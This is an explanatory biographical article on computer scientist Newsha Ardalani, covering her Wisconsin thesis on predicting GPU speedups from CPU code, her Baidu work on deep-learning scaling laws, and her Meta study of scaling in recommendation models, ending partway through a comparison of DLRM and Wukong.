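# Newsha Ardalani: from computer architecture at Wisconsin to scaling research at Baidu and Meta

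## Career outline and doctoral work at Wisconsin, to 2016

Newsha Ardalani is a computer scientist whose papers range from processor performance to the training data of AI models. She received her doctorate in computer sciences from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2016, with a dissertation in computer architecture, the study of how processors are built and what makes programs run fast on them. From 2017 to 2019 she published from the Silicon Valley lab of the Chinese company Baidu, where she, Joel Hestness, Gregory Diamos and others measured how the error of deep learning models falls as their training data grows. She began publishing from Meta in 2021, and Meta AI's profile page for her co-author, *Carole-Jean Wu*, lists one of her Meta papers from as late as November 2025. She moved between the two companies at some point from 2019 to 2021, but the affiliations on her papers do not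 show exactly when.

Her doctoral work concerns two kinds of processor, the central processing unit (CPU) and the graphics processing unit (GPU). A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor, with a few fast cores that each work through one sequence of instructions. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores that perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once. Few entire programs suit a GPU, so programmers move only the pieces that do. These self-contained, computation-heavy pieces are called kernels. A kernel's speedup is how many times faster it runs on the GPU than on the CPU. For example, a kernel that takes ten seconds on the CPU and half a second on the GPU has a speedup of 20. A speedup below 1 means the kernel runs slower on the GPU.

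Both the thesis and the later papers use some machine learning terms. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it, which training adjusts to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The training set is the collection of examples the model learns from. Researchers count the compute of a training run in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The models in the dissertation are tiny by the standards of her later work, with around twenty parameters each and a training set of little more than a hundred examples.

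### Whether a program is worth porting

Rewriting or porting a kernel for a GPU is slow. The programmer has to pick an algorithm, divide the work among thousands of threads and place the data in several kinds of memory, and usually learns only at the end whether the effort was worthwhile. In *Cross-Architecture Performance Prediction Using Machine Learning* (2016), Ardalani assumed that each algorithm would take one to two weeks, so trying a handful could take months.

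Knowing the speedup in advance would also help programmers decide which part of a program to port to the GPU first. Her example is a program with two parallel regions. The first takes 60% of the running time and could run twice as fast on a GPU, while the second takes 40% and could run 100 times as fast. A programmer using a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, would choose the first region. Porting only that region makes the whole program 1.43 times faster, compared with 1.66 times for porting only the second.

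Experienced GPU programmers have rules of thumb. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, which execute the same instruction together. One rule is to avoid branch divergence, where an if-statement sends threads of the same warp different ways and the warp has to go through both paths. Another is to have the 32 threads read neighbouring addresses, so that the hardware can merge (coalesce) the reads into a single memory transaction.

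Ardalani gave three reasons why such rules fall short. They don't show how to weigh a good property against a bad one when a kernel has both. How the properties interact also depends on the hardware. And sometimes the effect is the opposite of what a rule predicts. Irregular branches, for example, slow the CPU as well as the GPU, because the CPU predicts the outcome of each branch and loses time when the prediction is wrong. If they slow the CPU more than the GPU, the GPU's speedup over the CPU increases.

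### Dynamic XAPP: measuring the running program

Her answer was XAPP, a method that uses CPU code to predict GPU performance. Ardalani, Karthikeyan Sankaralingam and Xiaojin Zhu (2014) had already examined the effort of GPU programming in a Wisconsin technical report. *Cross-Architecture Performance Prediction (XAPP) Using CPU Code to Predict GPU Performance* (2015), which she wrote with Clint Lestourgeon, Sankaralingam and Zhu, presented the method at MICRO, a major computer architecture conference. Sankaralingam was her doctoral advisor, and Zhu sat on her committee with Mark D. Hill, David A. Wood and Dan Negrut.

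The idea is easy to write down. The time a kernel takes on a GPU depends on the kernel and on the GPU. Hold the GPU fixed, call it *x*, and the time becomes a function of the program's properties alone:

$$T_{\text{GPU}} = F_x(f_0, f_1, f_2, \dots)$$

The constants of $F_x$ represent the hardware. Properties such as the mix of arithmetic or the regularity of memory access belong to the algorithm, so one can measure them on the CPU version before writing any GPU code. Ardalani and her co-authors claimed that this formulation was new, but not the off-the-shelf machine learning they used.

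To use the tool, a programmer marks the region of interest and runs the CPU program under instrumentation, software that records what each instruction does as it executes. This yields 27 properties. Several of them imitate a warp. For memory access, the tool takes 32 successive executions of the same load or store instruction, treats them as if 32 GPU threads had issued them together, and counts the memory transactions they would need. If $w_i$ is the share of such groups that need $i$ transactions, then memory utilisation is

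$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} \frac{w_i}{i},$$

which is 1 when every group coalesces perfectly and 1/32 when none does at all. Divergence gets a similar treatment: the tool cuts the history of each branch into windows of, say, 32 decisions and takes the share of windows in which the decisions disagree.

The training set pairs these properties with measured GPU times for kernels that already exist in both versions. The Wisconsin group collected 42 kernels from public benchmark suites and their own small test programs, and made another 80 by altering inputs or code. They used these 122 kernels to train regression models, which are formulas that add up weighted properties. The group built each model by adding one property at a time, choosing whichever most improved the fit, and included the product of two properties where that helped enough.

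Twenty-seven properties are a lot for 122 examples, and plain linear regression did poorly. An exhaustive search for the best combination of four properties produced a model that fitted the training set well but predicted new kernels poorly. A version with added validation was too sensitive to small changes in the training set. So the group trained 100 models, each on a random resample containing about 63% of the distinct training kernels.

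The 100 models each predict a different GPU time for a new kernel, and the predictions are often far apart. For one kernel with a true speedup of 10, the predicted speedups ranged from 1 to 40. XAPP sorts the predicted times, averages the 60 around the median, and divides the measured CPU time by that average. Averaging all 100 gave an error of 49.3%, against 22.4% for the middle 60. Using the median alone gave 26.0%, so the exact cut matters much less than removing the outliers.

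The case studies include SRAD, an image-processing program whose four kernels were all absent from the training set. Its main kernel visits every pixel, subtracts the pixel's value from those of its four neighbours, runs the differences through a chain of multiplications and divisions, and clamps the result between 0 and 1. GPUs handle the divisions well, but the clamping adds branches, and the neighbours' positions come from lookup tables, so a programmer reading the code cannot easily tell how well the reads will coalesce. XAPP measures the share of divisions, the memory utilisation, and the share of windows in which the branches disagree. The 100 models predict GPU times from these numbers, and the average of the middle 60 implies a speedup of 15.6, compared with a measured speedup of 34.4.

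| SRAD kernel | Share of CPU time | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of each pixel | 0.3% | 76.4 | 108 |
| Neighbour differences (main kernel) | 88% | 15.6 | 34.4 |
| Image update | 8.8% | 3.63 | 3.7 |
| Logarithm of each pixel | 0.4% | 87.3 | 109 |

That is an error of 54.6%, the largest among the ten kernels in that test set. The prediction still leads to the right decision, because the group regarded only speedups below 4 as not worth the effort. With the four kernels combined and the remaining 2.5% of the running time left on the CPU, the whole program would be 9.5 times faster according to the predictions and 13.4 times faster according to the measurements.

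The average error over 100 tests was 26.9%, which Ardalani rounds to 27% in the dissertation's abstract. The abstract gives this figure for "more than 120 real-world kernels", but that is the size of the whole dataset. Only 24 kernels qualified for testing, because the training set could not contain a modified version of a test kernel. For each test, the group drew ten of the 24 at random and trained on the rest of the dataset. The average error in a single test ranged from 15% to 46%. On a second GPU the overall average was 36%. Errors of this size are tolerable for a tool that has to distinguish a threefold speedup from a thirtyfold one.

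The method did worse in two other checks in the dissertation. When Ardalani left out each kernel in turn, rather than only the 24, the error rose to 32%, and the model predicted a speedup of 1.0 for a ray-casting kernel with a measured speedup of 21.1. This seems to be the same kernel that the case studies present as a success, with a predicted speedup of 21.29, though she notes there that some of the case-study examples come from the training data. When she added small test programs full of sines, exponentials and square roots to the training set, the error rose to 4,654%. She explains that properties tied to those operations dominated the models and masked the memory and branch properties that govern finer differences in speed.

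### Static XAPP: reading only the source code

Instrumentation makes a program run 10 to 1,000 times slower. Measurement took minutes for most kernels in the dataset, but hours or days for about 7% of them. The second half of the dissertation is about how much can be learned about a program without running it.

Static XAPP analyzes the intermediate code that a compiler first produces from source code. The programmer marks the loop to spread across GPU threads, and the tool computes ten properties, including the share of memory accesses that would coalesce, the share of branches that might diverge, and the amount of arithmetic per memory access. These values are rough because source code alone does not show how often a loop will run or which way a branch will go. Ardalani therefore reduced each value to "high" or "low", since a rough estimate usually falls on the correct side of a single threshold.

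Ten such properties allow 1,024 different descriptions of a kernel. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then classifies them. Each tree is a sequence of high-or-low questions built from a random resample of the training set, and each question uses one of three randomly chosen properties. The trees vote on whether the speedup is above or below a threshold that the user sets. To check that the missing information has little effect on accuracy, Ardalani varied the unknown branch probabilities and loop counts over a wide range and took the majority prediction. It matched the true speedup range for 31 of 34 kernels with branches and 21 of 23 with loops.

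A short version, *A Static Analysis-based Cross-Architecture Performance Prediction Using Machine Learning*, came out three years later, in 2019, when Ardalani was already at Baidu. Her co-authors were Urmish Thakker, who had by then moved to the chip designer Arm, and Aws Albarghouthi and Sankaralingam, both at Wisconsin.

In the dissertation's abstract, Ardalani reports 98% accuracy for predicting the speedup range, while the figure in the 2019 paper's abstract is 94%, averaged across thresholds. The detailed results in the two texts agree with each other but not with either abstract. With the threshold at a speedup of 3, accuracy is 94% (although one table in the dissertation prints 90%). The 2019 abstract mislabels this 94% as an average. Averaged over thresholds up to 100, accuracy is 86% on one GPU and 83% on the other.

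The 98% appears in the body of the 2019 paper as a different quantity, the negative predictive value. The model judged 62 kernels to have a low speedup, and 61 of them did. The figure in the dissertation's abstract probably came from this fraction, though Ardalani does not explain it there and rounds the same fraction to 99% in the relevant chapter. The difference between 98% and 94% therefore does not show that the tool got worse between 2016 and 2019.

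In the 2019 data, 88 of 156 kernels had a speedup above 3, so always predicting "high" would have been right 56% of the time. The tool's 94% accuracy is clearly better, but the figure is probably somewhat too high. The test was easier than the one for Dynamic XAPP because it left out one kernel at a time and kept modified versions of that kernel in the training set. Some of the labels also conflict. The kernel fft1 has a measured speedup of 8.1 in one table of the dissertation but is classed as 3 or less in another, apparently on the same GPU, and SRAD's main kernel seems to have the same problem.

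Ardalani also tried the static tool on a program from outside the benchmark suites. Biostatisticians at Wisconsin had about 2,000 lines of code that took a month to produce results, and they had no experience with GPUs. Two functions accounted for 84% of the running time. Ardalani first had to write new CPU versions of both, because the originals relied on library calls or could not run in parallel. Static XAPP predicted a GPU speedup below 7 for each function. This was correct for the one that took more of the running time, with measured speedups between 0.8 and 4 depending on the input. The other ranged from ten times slower to 135 times faster as the input grew, which Static XAPP could not predict because its analysis does not use the input. But that function took only 14% of the running time, so the predicted speedup for the whole program, 2.5, still fell within the measured range of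 1 to 2.97.

### Limits and later work

Ardalani's dissertation describes several limitations of the tools. The predicted speedup excludes the time needed to copy data between CPU and GPU memory. It is measured against a single CPU thread, so a program that already uses all its CPU's cores would gain less. It also assumes that the GPU version keeps the same algorithm. Only five kernels in the original dataset used texture or constant memory, two special kinds of GPU memory, which was too few to train the model on their effect. Every new GPU needs fresh measurements and a new model, which takes about an hour for Dynamic XAPP. The static version cannot analyse library code that is missing at compile time, and it tends to underrate kernels with unpredictable branches. Ardalani advised programmers to treat the output as an estimate and keep examining the code themselves. She also conceded that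 programmers would not need XAPP if compilers could automatically translate ordinary CPU code into good GPU code, though the compilers she tried did badly on irregular kernels.

In *A Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Computer Architecture Design*, Penney and Chen (2019) compare both versions of XAPP with an approach by Baldini and colleagues that predicts only whether a GPU would help. They correctly state that the 94% figure applies to the threshold of 3. For Dynamic XAPP they quote an error of 11.6%, which is the geometric mean over one test set of ten kernels and is much lower than the 26.9% average over a hundred sets. They also say the tool was right about several kernels that human experts got wrong, but the case studies had no panel of experts. The XAPP group used its own judgement, which it called subjective, of what a programmer would find hard to predict. Research on the problem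 has continued elsewhere. A group at the University of Maryland lists *Predicting Cross-Architecture Performance of Parallel Programs* (2024) under machine learning, performance modelling and scheduling.

In her dissertation acknowledgments, Ardalani thanks several fellow architecture students at Wisconsin, including Joel Hestness, with whom she published at Baidu a year later.

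## Baidu, 2017 to 2019: how error falls with data, and what further progress would cost

At Baidu, Ardalani worked on predicting the error of large deep learning models from measurements of smaller models trained on small parts of a dataset. Her thesis had likewise used easier measurements to predict a result that was harder to obtain. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. In all four areas, the error fell along a power law as the training set grew.

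According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s looked for progress in new architectures, or new ways of arranging and connecting a model's parts. The Baidu group thought such advances often depended on "unreliable epiphany" and proposed using more data and computation as a lower-risk complement.

Ardalani is the third of the paper's nine authors, after Joel Hestness and Sharan Narang and just before Gregory Diamos. The paper does not list each author's contributions, so the author order is the only evidence of her share in it.

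### How the group measured a learning curve

A learning curve is the relation between the size of the training set and a model's error on new data. The power law has the form

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha m^{\beta}$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The constant $\alpha$ sets the height of the curve. The exponent $\beta$ is negative and sets how fast the error falls. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope $\beta$.

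The group shuffled each dataset so that any part would resemble the whole, then cut it into pieces that roughly doubled in size: 0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. The largest piece was a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. The group scored every model on a validation set that shared no examples with the pieces.

The group then looked for the best-fitting model for each piece. They took one of the most accurate architectures of its day and removed regularisation, the measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. For the smallest piece, they tried many versions with different numbers of layers and units and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They then estimated how much larger the model should be for the next piece, trained a range of candidates and again kept the best. They plotted the lowest error for each piece against its size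 to get the learning curve. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest training runs lasted six weeks.

Searching for a new model at each dataset size matters because a model of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. Its error then follows a power law plus a constant, $\alpha m^{\beta} + \gamma$, and levels off at $\gamma$. Two translation models of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, had exponents of -0.360 and -0.300. When the group let the model grow with the data, the power law continued for longer, but the exponent was only about -0.128. Earlier theory had mostly predicted -0.5 or -1, so real models gained much less from extra data than predicted.

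Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the small data region, a model does no better than guessing. Their image models stayed there until they were trained on about 25 pictures of each of 1,000 kinds of object. In the power-law region, more data lowers the error predictably. In the irreducible error region, the curve flattens because some examples have wrong labels and some answers, such as the next word in a sentence, can't be fully determined from the input. The group saw this flattening only in toy problems, not in any of the four applications.

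### What the exponents mean

Doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{\beta}$. For the word language models, which predict the next word of a text, this factor is $2^{-0.066} = 0.955$, a reduction of about 4.5%. For image classification it is $2^{-0.309} = 0.807$, a reduction of about 19%. Halving the error takes $2^{1/|\beta|}$ times as much data, which is about 36,000 times as much for word models and 9 times as much for images. The group measured the exponents in the table below, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

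| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Reduction from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word language models | Loss | -0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
| Character language models | Loss | -0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens (words or word pieces) | -0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | -0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
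| Image classification | Wrong first guess | -0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

The 36,000 figure illustrates how flat the curve is, but it is not a realistic forecast, because the curve would level off before the loss had halved. The best word models of the time had a loss of 3.37. Half of that is well below 2.48, which the Baidu researchers later took to be close to the lowest possible loss for English text.

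Comparisons between tasks also need care, because the exponent depends on how error is measured. The same image models had an exponent of -0.309 when only the first guess counted and -0.488 when any of five guesses could be right.

On the largest pieces, the error often drifted above the straight line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning, and for large language models they closed much of the gap by changing the batch size (how many examples the model processes per step) and the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). They were probably right, but this means they partly used the power law to judge the same results they were using to test it.

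### Better architectures and larger models

The most surprising finding was that a model's architecture had little effect on how fast its error fell with more data. For word models, the group compared a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with a recurrent highway network. Both are recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, but they are built quite differently. Their loss still fell at almost the same rate. Increasing the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5% less accurate but did not change that rate. In speech recognition, two very different designs had exponents of -0.299 and -0.296.

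A better model or training method lowered $\alpha$, which shifts the whole curve down, but did not change $\beta$. With character models, for example, switching to the training algorithm Adam lowered the loss by about 5% at every data size. On a curve with an exponent of -0.094, getting the same reduction from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data. The same percentage reduction replaces more data when the curve is flatter.

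The evidence for this was fairly narrow. Both language architectures were recurrent, and the image experiments used a single family of networks. The text also gives the exponents of the word models as equal to within 1%, while the appendix lists slightly different values of -0.066 for the LSTM and -0.070 for the highway network. The group wrote cautiously that they had "yet to find" anything that changed the exponent, and suggested that future work look at how the data is filtered or augmented.

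They also measured how large the best model was for each subset of the training data. Model size followed a power law in the amount of data too, with exponents mostly between 0.57 and 0.78, so models grew more slowly than their training sets. With ten times as much data, the best two-layer LSTM had about five times as many parameters, and the best image model about four times as many.

One practical use is to compare architectures on small datasets, which takes less compute, and scale up only the best. But Hestness and colleagues warned that a badly tuned model may do no better than guessing even when it has enough data for the power-law region, and they had no reliable method for deciding how much data is enough.

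### The price of human-level accuracy and beyond

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos used these curves to estimate what further progress would require. They collected accuracy targets from experts and earlier studies, then used the power law to calculate how much data each target would need and how large a model would fit that data.

| Task | Best result at the time | Target | Growth in data | Growth in model |
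|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word language models | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times |
| Character language models | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times |
| Translation | 28% error | 12% | 750 times | 90 times |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% error | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times |
| Image classification | 19.4% error | 5% | 81 times | 12 times |

The word-model case shows how the calculation works. A nat is a unit of information, and a loss of 3.37 nats per word means that the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 3.4%. At 2.48 nats the probability is about 8.4%. The required growth in data is

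$$\left(\frac{3.37}{2.48}\right)^{1/0.066} \approx 100$$

which takes the training set from 768 million words to 77 billion. The size of the best word model grows with the data to the power of 0.68, and $100^{0.68}$ is about 23. The model would therefore grow from about 1 billion parameters to 23.8 billion.

Such projections are very sensitive to the exponent. For character models, the published exponent of -0.092 implies a need for 836 times as much data, while -0.090 gives the published figure of 971. For speech, the published exponent and target imply about 20 times as much data, but the published figure is 33, with no explanation for the difference. The headline range of 33 to 971 is best read as a rough indication.

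The rest of the paper is closer to Ardalani's training in computer architecture. The three researchers counted the FLOPs and memory traffic of each training step and estimated how long the step would take on an accelerator, a chip for training models, with roughly the specifications of Nvidia's V100 GPU. They assumed that the chip could reach 80% of its peak computing speed and 70% of its peak memory speed, and that the slower of computation and memory traffic would determine the time per step. For the large word model, a step's 1,444 trillion FLOPs take 115 seconds and its 41.5 terabytes of memory traffic take about 66, so the step takes 115 seconds. At that rate, one epoch, a single pass through the training set, would take about 84 years on one accelerator. The character model would take about 9,600 years, but the image and speech models only about three months each.

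Hestness and colleagues then worked out how to train the word model at about a week per epoch:

1. They replaced the LSTM with a cheaper variant, which brought the ideal time down to 2,707 days. A more realistic account of how often the chip has to reload data from memory raised this to 4,671 days. (A table in the paper has 4,071, but only 4,671 fits the authors' own calculation that they needed a 667-fold reduction to reach seven days.)
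2. They divided each batch of examples among 512 copies of the model, which reduced the time to 11.1 days. Each copy needed about 126 GB of memory, while one accelerator had 32 GB.
3. They spread each copy over four accelerators, one for each layer, for a total of 2,048. An epoch now took 7.2 days.
4. One layer, the table that turns words into numbers, was still too large for its accelerator. They split it into three parts and moved two of them to accelerators with room to spare.

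The plan uses only 14.5% of the accelerators' computing power because they spend much of their time waiting for each other. A single epoch takes about 40 accelerator-years.

The paper's forecast of scale held up well. The three researchers expected models to reach hundreds of billions of parameters, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. Developers of large models also split them across many accelerators, much as the researchers had planned. But GPT-3 is a transformer, an architecture that processes all the words of a training passage in parallel and relates them to one another directly. Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks in language modelling, so the paper's running times became much less relevant. So did its detailed hardware advice, which called for larger memories and on-chip caches to suit recurrent networks.

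### Who found scaling laws first

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from data, parameters or compute. No single group discovered the pattern. Researchers at Bell Labs were already describing predictable learning curves in 1993, when it could take three weeks to train one model on 60,000 examples. The Baidu group credited Michele Banko and Eric Brill, whose 2001 results on choosing between easily confused words seemed to follow a power law in the amount of text. It also credited Deep Speech 2, a 2016 speech recognition project whose authors included Diamos and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Hestness and colleagues believed they were the first to measure how both error and model size change with data across many applications.

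Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, went further in several ways. Working mostly at OpenAI, with Amodei as the last author, they studied transformers and varied model size and compute as well as data. The loss followed a power law in each, with exponents of -0.076 for parameters, -0.095 for data and -0.050 for compute. They combined the first two into one formula,

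$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens in the training set, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If data is unlimited, the second term vanishes and only model size matters. If the model is unlimited, only data matters.

They also calculated how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. They recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. The Baidu papers had not provided this guidance. Researchers at DeepMind revised it in 2022, concluding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

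Kaplan and colleagues cited both Baidu papers and called them "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", but pointed out a disagreement about how data should grow with model size. In Baidu's word models, the size of the best model grew with the data to the power of 0.69, so a model eight times larger would be the best size for about 20 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues found that about five times as much was enough. However, the two groups had asked somewhat different questions. Baidu looked for the best model for a given dataset, without regularisation, while OpenAI looked for the amount of data that would keep a given model from overfitting, with regularisation.

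The OpenAI results partly support Baidu's finding on architecture. Kaplan and colleagues found that among transformers of equal size, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. But LSTMs matched transformers only on tokens early in a passage and fell behind on later ones. The LSTM comparison varied model size rather than the amount of data, so it does not directly test Baidu's claim about the data exponent.

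### The claims in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a policy use for the loss that the Baidu group plotted. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use the loss from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as a shared measure of progress for safety standards. The paper gives OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code, which none of them had seen in training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka takes them as evidence that progress in pretraining has not levelled off. These data therefore still show no sign of the irreducible error region.

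Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. They measured the loss against time, not data, so the result does not show that the exponent has changed. Developers may have used more compute or used it more efficiently. A METR staff member, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

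Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, useful for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on development. He also pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

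Large gains in compute efficiency can be consistent with the Baidu group's view that data and computation are the more dependable route to progress. Such gains can come from better training methods as well as new architectures, and neither need change the scaling exponent. With the 2020 compute exponent of -0.050, an improvement that lowers the loss by 5% at every scale has the same effect as using about 2.8 times the compute. A series of such improvements could reduce the loss more than the growth in computing power does, without changing the exponent. Researchers are still investigating whether design choices can also change the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) addresses this question.

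## Meta, 2022: scaling laws for recommendation models

At Meta, Ardalani applied the Baidu approach to the models that choose which posts and ads people see. In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022), she, Carole-Jean Wu, Zeliang Chen, Bhargav Bhushanam and Adnan Aziz measured how the loss of a click-prediction model falls with more data, parameters and compute. They found that adding data still helped, but enlarging the model had almost stopped helping. They limited this conclusion to the architecture they had tested. Within two years, other teams at Meta published architectures that kept improving as they grew.

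### How a click-prediction model works

A recommendation model of this kind estimates the probability that a particular user will click on a particular item. The model in the 2022 study closely resembles DLRM. Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, including Wu, published that design with open code in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (2019), when Meta was still Facebook.

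Some of the model's inputs are numbers, such as the user's age or the time of day. Others are categories, such as the web pages the user viewed recently. A neural network can't do arithmetic on a web page, so DLRM has embedding tables, with a row of adjustable numbers for each category. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It looks up the row for each category in the input. If one input contains several categories, such as five recent pages, it combines their rows into one.
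2. A small network turns the numerical inputs into a list of the same length as a row.
3. For every pair of these lists, it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. This gives one number per pair, which lets the model learn, for example, that readers of one site tend to click on ads for another.
4. A second network turns these numbers, together with the processed numerical inputs, into a probability.

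According to Supercomputing System AI Lab's *RecScale* (2025), embedding tables hold 99% of the parameters in industrial models, but most of the computing happens outside these tables. A table with a row of 64 numbers for each of 10 million web pages has 640 million parameters, and looking up one page reads only 64 of them. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters and uses all of them for every example.

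Language models have an embedding table for their vocabulary too, but it is a much smaller part of the model. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted parameters in 2020. The same rule would leave out about 99% of a recommendation model's parameters, so Ardalani and her colleagues studied the tables as well as the layers.

### Four ways to enlarge the model

The group used a production model and production data. The smallest training set had 5 million examples, and each later set was twice the size of the one before, up to 5.12 billion. They chose this range so that a training run would take less than a day on 8 to 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs. They drew the examples at random and trained every model for one epoch.

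They enlarged or shrank the model in four ways:

| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| More rows in each embedding table | 1/64 to 8 times the production model |
| Wider tables, with more numbers per row | 4 to 1,024 numbers |
| Wider top layers, which produce the final prediction | 1/256 to 32 times the production model |
| Wider layers throughout the network | 1/8 to 8 times the production model |

When they widened the layers, they left the embedding tables out of the parameter count, because with the tables included the count would hardly have changed. They calculated training compute by multiplying the FLOPs per example by the number of examples.

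Their measure of loss was normalized entropy. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gave to what the user actually did in example $i$, whether that was to click or not, and let $p$ be the average click rate. Then over $N$ examples

$$\text{NE} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i}{(1-p)\log(1-p) + p\log p}$$

A model that always predicts the average click rate scores 1, and lower is better. Without dividing by the bottom term, a model could appear good just because clicks are rare. The group divided all published results again by the lowest loss in any of their experiments, so their best run has a published loss of 1.00.

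### Why the largest exponent promised the least

The group fitted a power law plus a constant,

$$L(x) = \alpha x^{-\beta} + \gamma$$

where $x$ is the amount of data, parameters or compute. The minus sign is part of the formula here, so $\beta$ is positive, unlike in the Baidu papers, and $\gamma$ is again the floor where the curve levels off. In the table below, the last column follows from the exponents.

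| What grows | Exponent β | Share of the loss above the floor that tenfold growth removes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.09 to 0.12 | 19% to 24% |
| Compute | 0.12 to 0.15 | 24% to 29% |
| Parameters | 0.4 to 7.6 | 60% to almost 100% |

The large exponent for parameters makes them seem by far the best thing to scale, but it also means that the curve reaches its floor quickly. Suppose a small model starts 0.10 above the floor. With an exponent of 1, making it ten times larger reduces the gap to 0.01, and another factor of ten reduces it to 0.001. Any further growth can improve the model by at most 0.001. With an exponent of 0.1, the same two steps leave gaps of 0.079 and 0.063, so there is still much room for improvement. Ardalani and her colleagues concluded that industrial models were already on the flat part of the parameter curve. The steep part explains why it had been worthwhile to grow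 those models by four orders of magnitude in five years.

The floor was about 0.98 and the best run had a loss of 1.00, so perfect scaling of this architecture could lower the loss by only about 2%. With a data exponent of 0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the gap between the loss and the floor by $10^{-0.1} = 0.79$. This shrinks the gap from 0.020 to about 0.016 and lowers the loss from 1.000 to 0.996. Halving the gap would take about a thousand times as much data.

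Even a 0.4% reduction can matter commercially. In *LLaTTE*, a study of Meta's ad models, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) considered a 0.02% reduction in normalized entropy enough to measurably affect revenue.

The floor is uncertain because the group's measurements along the data curve never came close to it. The largest training set was 1,024 times the size of the smallest, but with an exponent of 0.1, that increase only halves the gap between the loss and the floor. The estimate of the floor therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the measurements.

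### Data before parameters

Ardalani and her colleagues recommended treating data as a "first-class scaling approach" until a better architecture emerged. The best way to enlarge a model depended on which resource was scarce. For example, widening the tables used data more efficiently than widening the layers, but used compute less efficiently.

They also advised that hardware, which companies start designing three to five years in advance, be built for training on larger datasets rather than for larger models. At Baidu in 2019, by contrast, Ardalani and her co-authors had called for more memory to hold larger models.

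The obstacle to their plan was the limit on how long user data remains available. They suggested logging more examples, particularly of items that users did not click; using models trained on old data as teachers for new ones, which would pass on some of what the old data contained; or adding more features to each example instead of more examples.

For the longer term, Ardalani and her colleagues wanted to improve the exponent. They cited the Baidu finding that a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper, and therefore called the search for better architectures a short-term solution. They thought better-chosen data might do more, and mentioned data pruning as one possibility.

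The evidence comes from one private model and one private dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. Training for a single epoch is a smaller limitation than it may seem. In industry, models usually learn from a stream of new examples, and several passes over shuffled data are generally impractical, as Zhai, Liao and colleagues explain in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024). A more serious problem is that the group enlarged only one part of the model at a time. The unchanged parts may have limited the model's performance, in which case the experimental design would account for some of the saturation.

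### Two architectures that kept improving

Two teams at Meta met the condition about a better architecture in early 2024. In *Wukong*, the first team, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), cited the 2022 study, used DLRM as a baseline and scaled the model up further. Their dataset had 146 billion examples, about 29 times as many as Ardalani's largest.

DLRM compares features only in pairs. Naumov and colleagues argued in 2019 that more complex combinations might not justify the extra computation. Wukong stacks several layers of these comparisons, each using the previous layer's results. The first layer combines up to two features, the second up to four and the third up to eight. Wukong might learn, for instance, that in the evening a certain ad appeals to young users of a certain language, which no single pair of features captures.

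| Model | Billions of FLOPs per example | Loss compared with a basic DLRM |
|---|---|---|
| DLRM | 1.4 | -0.11% |
| DLRM | 31 | -0.37% |
| DLRM | 71 | -0.36% |
| Wukong | 0.5 | -0.35% |
| Wukong | 1.25 | -0.45% |
| Wukong | 108 | -0.76% |

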